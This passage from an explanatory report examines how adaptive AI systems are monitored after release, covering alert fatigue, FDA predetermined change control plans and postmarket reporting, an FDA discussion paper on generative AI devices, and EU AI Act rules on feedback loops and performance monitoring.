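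Frequent alarms add to staff workload. If the shop's policy changes in an important way twice a year and the daily alarm catches both changes, only about one alarm in three will be genuine. Staff can stop responding to alarms as a result, a problem hospitals call alert fatigue. Price (2026), in *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI*, notes that the same alert may be useful in one clinic and annoying in another. Price also cites an analysis of problems with AI devices reported to the FDA, which found that most were technical, but that problems with how people used the devices were four times as likely to harm patients.

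The shop can keep its report short by listing changed entries first, ordering the rest by the purchases they affect, and moving unchanged ones to an appendix. It can also ask readers to predict a few of the system's choices before they approve anything. If a manager predicts wrongly after reading the report, they have either misread it or found a fault in it, and they can find out which before acting.

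### US rules for medical devices

Medical devices are a useful test of what regulators expect, because the FDA has to approve many of them and they increasingly contain AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026) counts about 1,450 authorized AI-enabled devices. According to Price, none of the devices authorized by early 2026 was adaptive in the sense of changing its own parameters automatically.

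The FDA handles planned changes mainly through the predetermined change control plan, which Congress authorized in 2022. The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their likely impact. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. In one of Price's examples, a plan lets a tool that helps clinicians assess skin lesions work with additional smartphone cameras, but the manufacturer would need a new application to sell the tool directly to patients.

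The plans are optional, as FDA officials explained in the webinar *Final Guidance* (2025), and the guidance isn't binding. The 2024 edition explicitly covered devices that update themselves automatically, so a plan could in principle allow an adaptive system. But the plan's tests check whether a changed device remains safe and effective. A skin-lesion tool could pass every accuracy test after it had started to rely on the rulers doctors place next to suspicious lesions in photographs.

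Monitoring after approval is weaker still. The FDA's database of device problems records individual injuries and malfunctions rather than overall performance. Price cites a study in which five devices accounted for 98% of the reports about AI devices from 2010 to 2023.

In a request for comments that closed in December 2025, the FDA asked how companies measure a device's performance in use and detect changes in its inputs and outputs. Industry groups replied that existing controls were sufficient, according to Regulatory Focus' *Industry groups urge FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. Congress has ordered the agency to assess whether it needs new powers to monitor AI devices after release.

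In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI. Its ideas for monitoring include periodic benchmark tests, clinicians' reviews of sampled outputs, and checks for declining performance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). Clinicians who review samples might well notice a habit the device has learned, but none of these ideas would require anyone to report it. The agency invited comments until 19 October 2026, and FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* stresses that the paper proposes no change in policy. The agency eventually aims to issue formal guidance, according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

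### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. If such a system continues to learn after release, its developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence its future inputs, and must address any feedback loops that remain. A recommender that retrains on purchases it caused has such a loop, although the shop's email system would not normally count as high-risk.

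Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life, so that they can check whether the system still complies with the Act. Article 43, much like the American change control plans, lets a provider describe future changes to a learning system in its first assessment, so that those changes don't require a new one.

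These duties don't apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

The rule on feedback loops comes closer to requiring a hypothesis report than anything in the American guidance, because a provider can hardly address a loop without knowing which outputs return as inputs and what the system does with them. But the Act doesn't require the provider to state the patterns the system has learned, and Article 72 covers performance and compliance. A provider could voluntarily add a pattern test to its planned checks. For a hiring system, it could change one field in each of 1,000 applications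 before each update and withhold any version whose choices shifted by more than a stated amount.
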